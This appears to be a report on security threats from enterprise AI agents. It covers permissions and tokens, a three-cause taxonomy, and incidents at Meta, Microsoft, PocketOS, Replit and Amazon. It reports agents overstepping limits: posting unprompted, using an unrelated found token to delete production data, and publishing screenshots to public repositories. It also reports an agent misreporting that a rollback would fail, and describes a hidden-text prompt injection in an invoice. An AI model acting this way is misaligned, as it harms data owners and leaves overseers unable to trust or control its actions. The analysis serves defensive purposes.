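# Security threats around enterprise AI agents: misbehaving agents, outside attackers and compromised employees

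## Enterprise agents, their access and three sources of harm

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. Companies now connect agents to their email, documents, databases and payment systems, and use the agents to answer customers, repair software and process invoices. This access makes agents useful but also creates the security problem, because an agent with a payment tool can send money to the wrong place, whereas a chatbot without tools can give a wrong answer.

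Harm can start in three places. The company's own agent may err or overstep. An outsider may manipulate the agent or break into the software around it. An intruder may also take over an employee's account and gain access to whatever agents that employee can use. In May 2026 the cyber security agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Three months later, OpenAI published *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs whose first example is an agent that handles invoices. That work involves money, so governments and vendors already differ on how much a company should entrust to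 agents.

### The parts of an agent

In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US standards agency NIST describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools. OpenAI calls that software the harness.

The model only takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or make a payment by itself. In a typical run, the harness sends the model the company's standing instructions, the user's request and a list of tools with a description of each. The model replies with the name of a tool and the values to fill in, such as the vendor database search tool and a supplier's name. The harness makes the call, adds the result to the text and sends everything back, and the model outputs the next step. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is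 finished. Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface that applications use to offer their functions to agents.

The model reads everything, from a manager's instruction to a supplier's PDF, as text in the same stream. Outsiders can exploit this by planting instructions in a document, a technique called prompt injection. Passwords and keys don't need to enter the stream, because the harness or a separate credential store can attach them when the agent makes a call. OpenAI therefore recommends keeping them out of the model's view.

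A harness can run on an employee's laptop, on a company server or at the AI provider. In all three places, the harness does not by itself confine the agent. On a laptop, for example, it may run system commands and open files, limited only by the laptop's own protections and the credentials stored on it.

OpenAI's guide compares three ways of handling the same invoice. An employee checks it against the purchase order and the vendor record, notices anything odd, and decides whether to go ahead or ask someone. Conventional software runs fixed checks quickly and stops at any input its rules don't cover. An agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses which tools to use, and adapts when information is missing. So an agent works at the speed of software and has much of an employee's latitude, but lacks the employee's habit of stopping to ask.

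Company controls tend to rely on one of those missing qualities. A clerk may be able to pay any approved vendor, and the company trusts her to know that she must not sign contracts. A payment program needs no such judgement, because its developers specified in advance everything it can do. An agent has neither reliable judgement nor a fixed set of actions, which is why so much of the advice on agents concerns access.

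### Whose permissions the agent uses

A credential is a password, key or token that proves a person's or program's identity to a system. Employees usually combine a password with a second check, such as a code on a phone. Programs mostly use API keys and tokens. An API key is a long string that often stays valid until someone replaces it. A token is issued by a system after a sign-in or an approval, and usually carries a set of permissions and an expiry time. Most tokens work for whoever presents them, so a thief who copies one doesn't need the password or the second check.

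Many agents get their tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize one application to act for them in another. For example, when an employee connects a scheduling agent to her work calendar, the agent's website sends her to Microsoft or Google, where she signs in and sees the permissions the agent requests. If she accepts, Microsoft or Google issues the agent a token for those permissions, often with a second, longer-lived token for getting replacements. The agent never receives her password. Her permission, called an OAuth grant, can keep working for months after she has forgotten about it, and changing her password does not necessarily revoke it.

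Grants of this kind can be far too wide. *AI Agent Security Risks*, from Huntress, a security company that monitors business networks, describes finding OpenClaw registered as a cloud application in companies' Microsoft environments. OpenClaw is an agent that can operate a user's computer and accounts. Some installations could read and write the whole company directory, change how people sign in, and issue further OAuth grants on behalf of other users. In many cases a single employee had given the agent access to a mailbox or calendar with one click, and nobody reviewed what the click allowed. An employee's consent normally covers only what that employee can reach, and directory-wide powers normally need an administrator's approval, so the worst of these cases probably involved a careless administrator as well. Huntress sells a product that lists such applications, and it gives no counts,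 so its account shows that these grants exist but not how common they are.

The simplest way to give an agent access is to give it the user's own permissions, so that it can open everything she can. In *Red-Teaming after Mythos*, a Latent Space podcast interview, Zico Kolter and Matt Fredrikson of the AI security company Gray Swan call this "a very standard default" and also a disaster. An employee accumulates access over years for dozens of duties, and an agent that summarises her meetings needs almost none of it. If the agent also signs in as the employee, the systems it uses may log its actions as hers.

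The alternative is a service account, which belongs to a program and has its own credentials and permissions. The company can then see what the agent did and shut it off without locking anyone out. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend a separate identity for every agent, with its own keys. But a service account often serves many people and accumulates the access they all need. A user with few rights may then get the agent to do what she could not do herself, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem.

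The agencies illustrate this with a hypothetical procurement agent. A company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all the agent's permissions, including the ability to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because a trusted agent account carries out each step.

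OpenAI's answer is to record both identities and tie them to a task. When an employee makes a request, the system creates a task token linked to the employee, the running agent and the permitted purpose. The agent exchanges this token for narrower, short-lived credentials, each valid for a specific resource and action. The resulting records can link a payment to the agent that made it and the person who requested it. The design is sensible, but the guide includes no measurements of how well it works in practice.

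All of this applies the old rule of least privilege, which gives a person or program only the access its task needs. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, proposes that a compromised agent should expose no more than a compromised user would. This standard is weak for an agent that borrows a user's permissions, because the agent meets it automatically and still has far more access than a single task requires. Least privilege is hard to apply to agents because companies assign access by job, and jobs change over months, while an agent's task can change from one request to the next. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found that respondents to NIST's notice widely agreed that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

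### Reach and blast radius

OpenAI's guide uses three terms to compare deployments. An agent's *reachable surface* is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take, and the places it can send things. Its *effective blast radius* is the damage it could still do with the company's security controls in force. Its *maximum completed effect* is the most serious result it can bring about before a person or another system has to make an independent decision.

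The guide applies them to an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. The agent can read sensitive records and prepare messages to outsiders, so its reachable surface is broad. If the company requires a person to approve each message before it goes out, that limits what the agent can send in messages. But the agent has already read the records, and the same data might still leave by another route, such as a web request that needs no approval. Considering only the approval rule would therefore underestimate the blast radius.

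Limits on single actions can mislead in a similar way. A hypothetical payment agent might have a cap of $5,000 per payment but no cap on the number of payments. It could make forty payments in a few minutes, sending $200,000 without any human decision, so its maximum completed effect is well above $5,000. A daily limit of $20,000 would reduce that maximum to $20,000 a day, and requiring approval for every new payee would prevent many of the worst uses of that money.

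OpenAI does not fully distinguish effective blast radius from maximum completed effect. The blast radius can reasonably be read as all the harm that the controls leave possible, and the maximum completed effect as the worst outcome the agent can reach unaided. Both depend on controls that block actions. A written instruction to the model not to exceed $5,000 changes neither, since the model may misread it or an attacker may persuade the model to ignore it.

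### Three sources of harm

An agent's access determines how severe the harm can be, but the three categories here are based on what starts the harm.

**Internal agent misbehaviour** is harm that begins with an organisation's own agent, with no attacker involved. The term does not imply malice, since the agent may misunderstand a request or complete a task in a way its user would never have approved. NIST's notice treats this as a security risk in its own right, because a model that nobody has tampered with can still threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a company's systems. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to news reports of a small consumer case of the same kind, in which a user had asked an AI assistant only for a place in a gym class. The assistant reportedly altered the gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the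 rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse that.

**External exploitation** is harm that begins when an outsider manipulates an agent or breaks into the software around it. The outsider may manipulate the agent just by putting text in an email that it reads. A break-in may use conventional methods, such as finding an unprotected entry point to the agent's server or taking over one of its tools.

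**Human compromise** is harm that begins when an intruder takes over a person's account, device or session. Intruders did this long before agents existed, but agents add amplification, the extra reach or speed an intruder gains because the account can use agents or has granted them access. In *Your Next Breach Will Involve an Agent*, Rebholz describes an attacker who captures an employee's account that includes the AI assistant Claude, which is already connected to the company's internal applications and data. The attacker no longer has to work from system to system. Rebholz considers this a more pressing danger than prompt injection. The argument is plausible, but it comes from a company that sells agent monitoring, and its one precedent, the costly 2023 break-in at the casino group MGM, relied on deceiving a help desk and involved no AI agent.

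These categories are a working classification, and security companies classify the threats in slightly different ways. Rebholz lists rogue agents, compromised credentials and supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into a software package that agents then install. Zenity, another agent security vendor, lists external, insider and autonomous threats, but its "insider" is a colleague who shares a file too widely, with no adversary involved. Cisco Duo, which sells sign-in security, puts misconfiguration first and considers it the most common threat. Misconfiguration and over-sharing are probably very common, but they count here as conditions that allow harm, because this classification sorts threats by what starts the harm. An overly broad permission can sit unused for a year until an agent uses it by mistake or an attacker finds it.

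The scheme has an obvious gap because none of its definitions fits a dishonest employee who uses her own account well. The joint government guidance describes a hypothetical employee who asks a software-patching agent to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. No outsider took part, nobody stole an account, and the agent followed its instructions. Yet the employee exploited the same weakness that an intruder with a stolen account would use, which is that the agent has more rights than the person instructing it.

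### One payment, three causes

OpenAI's invoice agent, for example, notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within the rules, but a renewal is a contract with legal consequences, and nobody asked the agent to make one.

OpenAI's example ends with the attempted payment. Suppose that the payment goes through, and that the agent uses its own service account to act on requests from an accounts clerk. A single line in the payment log records that the agent's account, acting for the clerk, paid the signing company $1,800 at 10:42. At least three different sequences of events could have produced that line.

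The first possibility is that, as OpenAI describes, the agent came across the expiry notice and the model inferred that a renewal would serve its task. This would be internal agent misbehaviour.

On the second, a supplier's invoice contained a sentence in tiny, pale type telling any system that processed the document to renew the signing subscription first. A reseller who earns commission on renewals may have put it there. The model treated the sentence as an instruction, so this is external exploitation.

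On the third, the source of harm was human compromise. An intruder had stolen the clerk's session overnight and asked the agent to renew the signing service, in order to send out forged contracts. The agent amplified the compromise because its account is allowed to make payments and the clerk's is not.

Investigators would have to look beyond the payment log to tell these cases apart. OpenAI advises companies to record who started the task, the relevant material the agent worked from, the action, any approvals and the result. These records would show an expiry notice and no request to pay on the first morning, and the planted sentence on the second. The third is harder to identify because the agent's records contain an ordinary request in the clerk's name. Only the unfamiliar device or location in the sign-in records suggests that someone else made it.

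The first response depends on the cause. If the agent made the error itself, the company should stop the task, try to cancel the renewal and block payments that lack a matching purchase order. If the agent followed a hidden instruction in the invoice, the company also has to withdraw the invoice and find every other agent run that read it, because the instruction may have worked on those too. Resetting the clerk's password would not help in this case, because the invoice would still contain the instruction. If an intruder is in the clerk's account, the company urgently needs to end her sessions, revoke her tokens, replace her credentials and look for OAuth grants that the intruder may have added. Switching off the agent would not be enough, because the intruder could still use her mailbox.

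Even with the right diagnosis, responders need to both end the agent's task and revoke its credentials, two jobs that are easy to confuse. OpenAI's guide points out that ending a task may leave a token valid at another service, and that revoking a credential does not stop work already under way. A company that does only one may see a second payment after it believes the incident is over.

OpenAI's remedy for the original example is to limit the agent's authority to routine invoices and require independent approval for any new commitment. That would have held up the payment on all three mornings, provided the approval request went to someone other than the clerk. If it had gone to her inbox, the intruder could have approved it. A genuine approver can also fail. In the Latent Space interview, the Gray Swan founders warn that people get used to giving consent when agents keep asking for it.

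## Accidental data exposure at Meta in March 2026

In March 2026, an AI agent at Meta posted an answer on an internal forum without being told to. An employee followed the advice, and for about two hours engineers could open company and user data they weren't authorised to see. The Information first reported the incident, based on internal messages and Meta's incident report, and most later accounts repeat its reporting.

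The harm in this case is accidental exposure, in which data becomes available to unauthorized people without anyone intending it. It is as much a security matter as intentional exposure. McDaniel (2026), in *AI Insider Threat*, points out that official definitions of an insider threat, including those of the US agencies CISA and NIST, depend on access, not intent. By that standard, a helpful agent with access to sensitive data can be an insider threat, just as a careless employee can.

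### The order of events

An employee asked a technical question on the forum, which is routine at Meta. A software engineer used an in-house agent tool, similar to OpenClaw, to analyse the question, and the agent posted its answer to the forum without the engineer's approval. The post was labelled as AI-generated, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*.

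The employee who had asked the question acted on the answer, according to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026). This set off what The Decoder calls a chain reaction, which gave unauthorized engineers access to systems holding sensitive data. By most accounts, the access lasted nearly two hours. Meta classified the incident as Sev 1, the second-highest level on its internal scale.

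Meta has not published its incident report, so outsiders can only guess at the technical details. The employee might, for example, have asked why a program could not read a dataset. One answer would have been to add a large engineering group to the dataset's list of permitted readers. The program would then have worked, but everyone in the group could also have read the data.

The advice was probably not the only cause. According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, Meta's internal report mentioned additional, unspecified issues that led to the breach. Privacy Guides reports that a Meta employee said other security issues had made the breach more severe. Perhaps a safeguard that should have caught the change was missing or broken.

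### The agent's part and the employee's part

The engineer asked the agent to analyse a question, but the agent also published the result without being asked to. It is unclear whether anyone had told the agent to check first. Either way, the software around the model did not require a person to confirm the post before it went out.

The employee made the change that exposed the data. She evidently had the permissions to make it, since it took effect.

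Some retellings merge these two steps and say that the agent bypassed Meta's access controls. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident*, an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, describes AI systems "autonomously acting without authorization, causing a major security breach". It also calls the tool "Meta's OpenClaw", although Meta had built its own. The Information's reporting does not support the claim of a bypass, because the unapproved action it describes is a forum post. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, which draws on The Information and quotes Meta's statement to the Guardian, also says that an engineer acted on flawed advice. The Information's opening sentence says that a "rogue" agent took action without approval that led to the exposure, so a reader could easily assume that the action was the change in access.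 The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* avoids this ambiguity by listing the agent's post and the employee's decision separately.

Removing the agent's access to sensitive data would not have prevented the exposure, because nothing in the reporting suggests that the agent used such access. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent "just needed a human to trust its output". By OpenAI's measure of maximum completed effect, this agent would have looked low-risk, because it could do little more than publish a post before a person had to decide whether to act on it. But that measure works only if the person decides independently, and an employee who follows an agent's advice without checking it is hardly doing so.

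Meta could have held the post until the engineer approved it. That would have given one more person a chance to spot the error, though perhaps a small one, since the engineer may have asked the agent because they didn't know the answer. A stronger control would require a second person to review any change that widens access to sensitive data, because that catches bad advice from any source.

The incident counts as internal agent misbehaviour because it began when the agent posted an answer without being asked, and no attacker was involved, but it is a borderline case. If the engineer had read the answer, found it convincing and posted it, the same data would have been exposed for the same two hours, and most people would have called it human error.

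### Meta's reply

Meta confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". That statement concerns what people did with the data and does not deny that they could reach it. Engadget reports that a source told The Information there was no evidence of anyone using the access or making the data public. This is believable, because the access was brief and limited to Meta's own staff, and many of the engineers may never have known they had it. But Engadget also suggests that the outcome may have been "dumb luck", and nothing in the published sequence of events shows that Meta's controls would have stopped an engineer who went looking. Meta rated the exposure Sev 1, which suggests that it took the incident seriously even though nobody appears to have exploited it.

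Meta also argued, correctly, that a human could have given bad advice. Engineers do follow wrong answers from colleagues and websites. The argument is fairly convincing for the employee's part of the incident, especially as the answer was labeled as coming from an AI.

It works less well for the agent's part. A colleague who answers a question has decided to answer it, but in this case no person made that decision. People who are unsure often stay silent or say they are guessing, and regular forum readers learn whose answers to trust. An agent can also answer far more questions in a day than any engineer, so it could spread more bad advice even if it were wrong no more often. The label may have been useful, but it evidently did not lead to enough checking.

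### Confidential emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot

At Meta, a person had to act before any data became visible, whereas a software fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot earlier in 2026 was enough to send protected emails to a model.

Copilot Chat answers questions about a user's work by searching their emails and documents and passing the results to a language model. Companies can give emails a sensitivity label such as "confidential" and set a data loss prevention policy, which in this case should have kept Copilot from using labelled emails. From about 21 January, Copilot Chat nevertheless summarised some labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft's notice, CW1226324, blamed a "code issue", according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. The fault did not affect inboxes, but Turner's *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential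 Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot* notes that it may have extended to whole threads in the two folders, including incoming messages.

The security company Cyberoo attributes the fault to filters on Microsoft's servers that should remove labelled text before it reaches the model. On this account, the model worked normally on text it should never have received. Better instructions to the model would not have fixed the problem, and customers could not repair the filters themselves. Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February but did not disclose how many organisations were affected, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*.

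Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That seems largely right, because the user had written the emails. The notice also appeared on a support dashboard for health service workers in England. According to a report carried by GMX, the NHS told the BBC that the emails had stayed with their creators and that no patient information had been exposed. If so, the fault was much milder than the Meta incident, where people could see data that was not theirs.

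Microsoft's further claim that its data protection policies "remained intact" is harder to accept, because customers had configured a policy to stop Copilot from processing these emails and Copilot processed them anyway. A company may have legal or contractual reasons to keep a document away from AI tools even when the user is allowed to read it. A summary may also lose the original's label, so that an employee pastes it into a message without realising it is confidential. According to Cyberoo, customers' security teams received no automatic warning. For some weeks, then, Copilot could process more data than those teams had reason to believe. No attacker was involved, unlike in the later cases where researchers showed how to steal data through Copilot.

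### A coding assistant and live passwords

A case from November 2026 involved credentials, which can do more damage than an ordinary document because they give access to other systems. In *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, Udinmwen (2026) reported for TechRadar that an AI coding assistant doing a routine code review could not find its configuration file, which holds the settings a program reads when it starts. The assistant then collected all the variables on the computer, apparently the environment variables, which are named settings that the operating system passes to programs. Developers often keep passwords in both configuration files and environment variables. Over ten sessions the assistant repeatedly read entire configuration files, and it leaked live production passwords and tokens for a human resources system.

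The story probably comes from NordLayer, a network security company, because TechRadar files it under NordLayer's product AI Scout. *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) had described the product a month earlier as giving a company one view of the AI tools, prompts and agents that its staff use. NordLayer therefore benefits when companies worry about what unseen assistants are doing. The account also emphasizes the assistant's admission that it had leaked secrets, which is weak evidence because a model can produce a fluent confession whether or not it is accurate. A log of the files the assistant opened would be much better evidence.

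Still, the mechanism is plausible. The model receives the full text of any file the assistant reads. If the model runs on a provider's servers, any passwords in the file have left the company at that point, even if the assistant never repeats them. They may also remain in saved session transcripts. An assistant that needs one setting could read only that line, but reading the whole file is easier and usually works. The next session may well repeat the mistake unless someone saves a correction where later sessions will load it.

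This case has a simpler remedy than Meta's. Following OpenAI's advice to keep credentials out of the model's view would let an assistant read every file in the project without seeing a live password.

### Permitted actions and lasting disclosure

In these three cases, Meta's employee was able to change the system, Copilot could already read the user's mailbox, and the coding assistant could open the files on the computer where it ran. The Copilot case comes closest to a breach of access rules, but the filter failed by itself. Because no one broke in, tools that watch for intruders would have had little to detect.

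The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026) describes the same pattern on a larger scale, found by the security company Glow. Developers had asked agents to show reviewers a visual change to a program. Until September 2026, the command-line tool for GitHub, the site where many companies store their code, could not attach images. Agents worked around this by creating public repositories (project folders open to anyone) and putting the screenshots there. One agent published a utility company's billing records through the personal account of a developer at a large manufacturer. At another company, more than a dozen agents saved the method as reusable instructions within a week, then uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings.

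Glow sells software to stop such actions and has not published how it counted the images, so the total of 13,000 deserves some caution. But its researchers reproduced the behaviour in a laboratory with a harmless test project, and the agent's recorded reasoning fits the explanation. The images would have appeared broken to reviewers if the agent had stored them in the private repository.

It is harder to say how much agents add to the leaks that people already cause. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) relays GitGuardian's finding that, in 2025, code changes made with AI assistance exposed secrets at about twice the rate of human developers' changes. GitGuardian, McDaniel's employer, sells tools for finding leaked credentials. Some of the difference may come from who uses the assistants and for what, since a beginner's quick project is more likely to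 contain a password even without AI.

Deleting the exposed copy does not reverse a leak, whoever caused it. Another security company, Apiiro, searched GitHub for a settings file in which the coding assistant Claude Code can save commands that a user has approved, including any passwords typed into them. It found 1,122 public copies containing at least one secret, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). Older versions of the file held another 734 secrets that were missing from all current copies, usually because someone had deleted the file. GitHub keeps a project's history, and other users can make their own copies of the whole project, which the owner does not control. Apiiro therefore advises developers to replace every exposed credential before cleaning up the files.

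Meta closed the access after two hours, but it could not undo the exposure of any data its engineers had already opened. A company can replace a leaked password before anyone uses it, but it has no similar remedy for a customer's billing records or private messages. A backup may restore a database lost to an agent's mistake, like the one PocketOS lost in April 2026, but it doesn't help once someone has read confidential data.

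## The deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026

At Meta, an employee made the harmful change after reading an agent's advice, but at PocketOS the agent made the change itself. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for running car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, the date the AI Incident Database gives, a coding agent deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it in about nine seconds. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and no attacker was involved.

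The two first-hand accounts mostly agree on how the deletion happened but disagree about who was to blame. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X the day after the deletion, while the data was still missing. Railway, which hosted the database, responded within days in a blog post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

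### The deletion and the recovery

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a version of the system that developers use for testing, separate from the production version that customers use. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, which Crane does not describe further, and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the virtual disk where Railway stores a database's files.

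The agent needed a credential to do that. According to Crane, it searched for one and found a Railway API token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service. The agent sent Railway's API a single request containing the token, the volume's ID and a delete command. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held production data.

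Railway stored a volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too. PocketOS's most recent remaining copy was three months old. Crane restored it, and on Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses rebuild reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

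More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On 27 April, Crane posted that Railway had recovered it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) says the data was restored "apparently in full", and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all of it back. Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for events such as hardware failure, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The agent's request had made the customer's backups look unavailable on Railway's dashboard, which probably added to the confusion.

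Some later accounts leave out the recovery. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), another of its AI-generated entries, records "significant data loss". The lasting harm was a weekend of disruption for PocketOS and its customers, and whatever cleanup followed.

PocketOS was also lucky in how the agent deleted the data. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a thread on Railway's help forum, a customer who had erased data from inside a database asked for the same recovery PocketOS had received. According to a reply, the two situations were very different because PocketOS's agent had deleted a whole volume, and Railway keeps a snapshot for that kind of event. If the agent had instead emptied the tables using the database's own password, Crane might have recovered only the three-month-old copy.

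### Where the chain could have broken

The database was lost only because five things went wrong in a row, starting with the credential mismatch. Obstacles like that come up constantly in software work, and no company can remove them all, but a company can control what an agent is able to do when it encounters one.

The agent then wrongly inferred that deleting a volume would fix the mismatch and that this volume belonged to staging. PocketOS had written rules for the agent, and Cursor adds its own. In its later explanation, the agent quoted a rule against destructive commands, but that rule covers commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code. The deletion was a request to a hosting company, so the rule did not strictly cover it, though a sensible engineer would have applied it anyway.

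Cursor could also have asked a person before running the command. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation on guardrails that can stop commands from altering or destroying production environments, but does not say whether PocketOS had set the agent to ask first. The word "delete" would have given a person who saw the request some warning, but the request identified the volume only by a long ID, with nothing to show that it was production.

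The third link was the token, which covered PocketOS's whole Railway account. Crane complains that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it has complete control. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed. Railway's tokens can also be limited to one workspace, or to a single environment within one project. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious.

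Both can be right, because these tokens, as far as Abdelwahab describes them, limit where the holder can act but not what the holder can do there. A token confined to staging would have prevented the deletion. But PocketOS needed this one to manage domains, presumably for its production services, and a token confined to production could probably still have deleted the production volume. Under the principle of least privilege, the token would have been able only to change domains. Railway offers finer permissions through OAuth, but it designed that route for outside applications. PocketOS could more easily have kept the token out of any file the agent could open.

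Fourth, the deletion took effect at once. A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the older API route that the agent used had no such delay. Railway has since added one. Crane also wants destructive actions to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving by text message or email. An agent could type the name itself, so approval through a separate channel is better, but a delay works even when nobody spots the mistake beforehand. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion, so a 48-hour delay would probably have limited the disruption to a short outage instead of a whole weekend.

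The deletion also wiped the backups, which were stored in the same volume as the original data. Crane reasonably objects that such copies don't protect against deletion. Railway's documentation did state that wiping a volume deletes its backups, though Crane says this was buried. A nightly copy held by another provider would have limited the loss to a day's bookings. That copy would have needed its own credential, stored separately, because an account-wide token might also have reached a copy kept elsewhere in PocketOS's Railway account.

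Fixing any one of the last three links would therefore have prevented the loss of three months of data. An independent backup was probably the best single fix for PocketOS, because it also protects against deletions inside the database and human error. But it would not have prevented the outage. To do that, PocketOS needed a token that the agent couldn't find or couldn't use to delete a volume.

### The agent's confession

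Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the environments shared the volume or read Railway's documentation, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane treats this as a confession and puts it in the title of the post. Futurism noted that Crane's account relies heavily on the AI's own diagnosis and is therefore "not wholly reliable".

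A session log could show whether parts of the confession are true, such as whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation. The agent's claim that it guessed is harder to verify. The model generated its answer from the text in its context, which probably included the rules, the deletion and Crane's question. An apology that goes through the broken rules is a likely continuation of such a text. Unless the model wrote down its reasoning at the time, it has no record of its reasons.

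The agent may really have assumed that the volume belonged to staging. But it could have written the same apology if it had never considered which environment the volume was in. The two possibilities call for different fixes, because an instruction to verify assumptions might help with the first but would do little for an agent that had not noticed it was making one.

A similar case at Replit, which sells a coding agent and hosts the software the agent builds, shows that an agent's account of an incident can be wrong. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the agent when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had put the project under a freeze meant to prevent any changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores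 an earlier version, would not work. Lemkin then wrote, in posts reproduced by LatestLY, that the rollback had worked.

The agent also said that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. Nobody could test that claim, and there is no good reason to trust it more than the agent's statement about the rollback, which Lemkin could test and which was false. False statements about recovery can also cause harm, since a user who believes that the data is gone may stop trying to recover it. Lemkin later told Fortune that, knowing what he knew by then, he would have challenged the agent.

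The deletion at Replit took fewer steps than the one at PocketOS because the agent did not have to search for a credential. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which "should never be possible", NDTV reported. The freeze was evidently an instruction to the agent, and nothing in the software enforced it. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, and it began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not make changes. When PocketOS's database was deleted nine months later, the company already had separate environments, but the token worked in both.

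### Agent fault and user error

Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and defers the question of the model's responsibility. PocketOS had used an expensive flagship model with explicit safety rules, as Crane says vendors tell developers to do. Crane also cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor employee admitted to "a critical bug" in the mode that should restrict an agent to reading and planning. Tom's Hardware had seen no response to the PocketOS deletion from either Cursor or Anthropic.

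Railway admitted some fault by changing its API and promising to review how customers create tokens. Abdelwahab also stresses that the agent chose a deletion nobody had requested, and recommends connecting agents through Railway's own MCP server instead. According to the post, the server's preset tools make it "not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong, because an agent can still pick the wrong tool from an approved list. The server does let users choose which projects an agent can reach, and it keeps long-lived tokens off their computers.

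In the post, Crane writes least about PocketOS's own part in the deletion. The company left a powerful token where the agent could read it and had no recent backup outside Railway. PocketOS can fairly blame Railway for not knowing what the token could do, but that doesn't explain why it had no such backup.

Another user blamed himself when an agent deleted his data. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, when it erased a live database holding years of course data. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation could not distinguish real systems from duplicates that were safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support. He wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting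 it carry out the changes from start to finish.

Amazon had a similar dispute over a service interruption in December 2025. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that engineers at Amazon Web Services had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers use to track their cloud spending. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. Employees said that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person operating them. The engineers had not needed a second person's approval, though they normally would have.

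Amazon published a rebuttal attributing the event to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (the set of permissions under which someone works). It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It added that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second event affecting Amazon Web Services "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon, so the company was disputing only its location.

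Amazon's account explains why Kiro was able to delete the environment but not why it chose to, and Amazon's rebuttal does not dispute that Kiro made that choice. Both sides have biases. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, and some of the employees who spoke to the newspaper were sceptical of AI tools at a time when management wanted 80 per cent of developers to use them every week. But their accounts are broadly compatible: an engineer had too much access, an agent using that access made a drastic choice, and no second person had to approve it. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for production access, addresses the lack of a second approval.

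An incident can involve both user error and agent fault. In both the Kiro and PocketOS cases, the harm began when an agent decided to delete something, and excessive permissions allowed it. If the newspaper's sources are right, the Kiro interruption counts as internal agent misbehaviour, even though Amazon is also right about the permissions. The label matters partly because it can determine whether anyone counts the event. According to Nolan, an internal Amazon document in March 2026 listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone removed the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

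### Cyera's 188 cases

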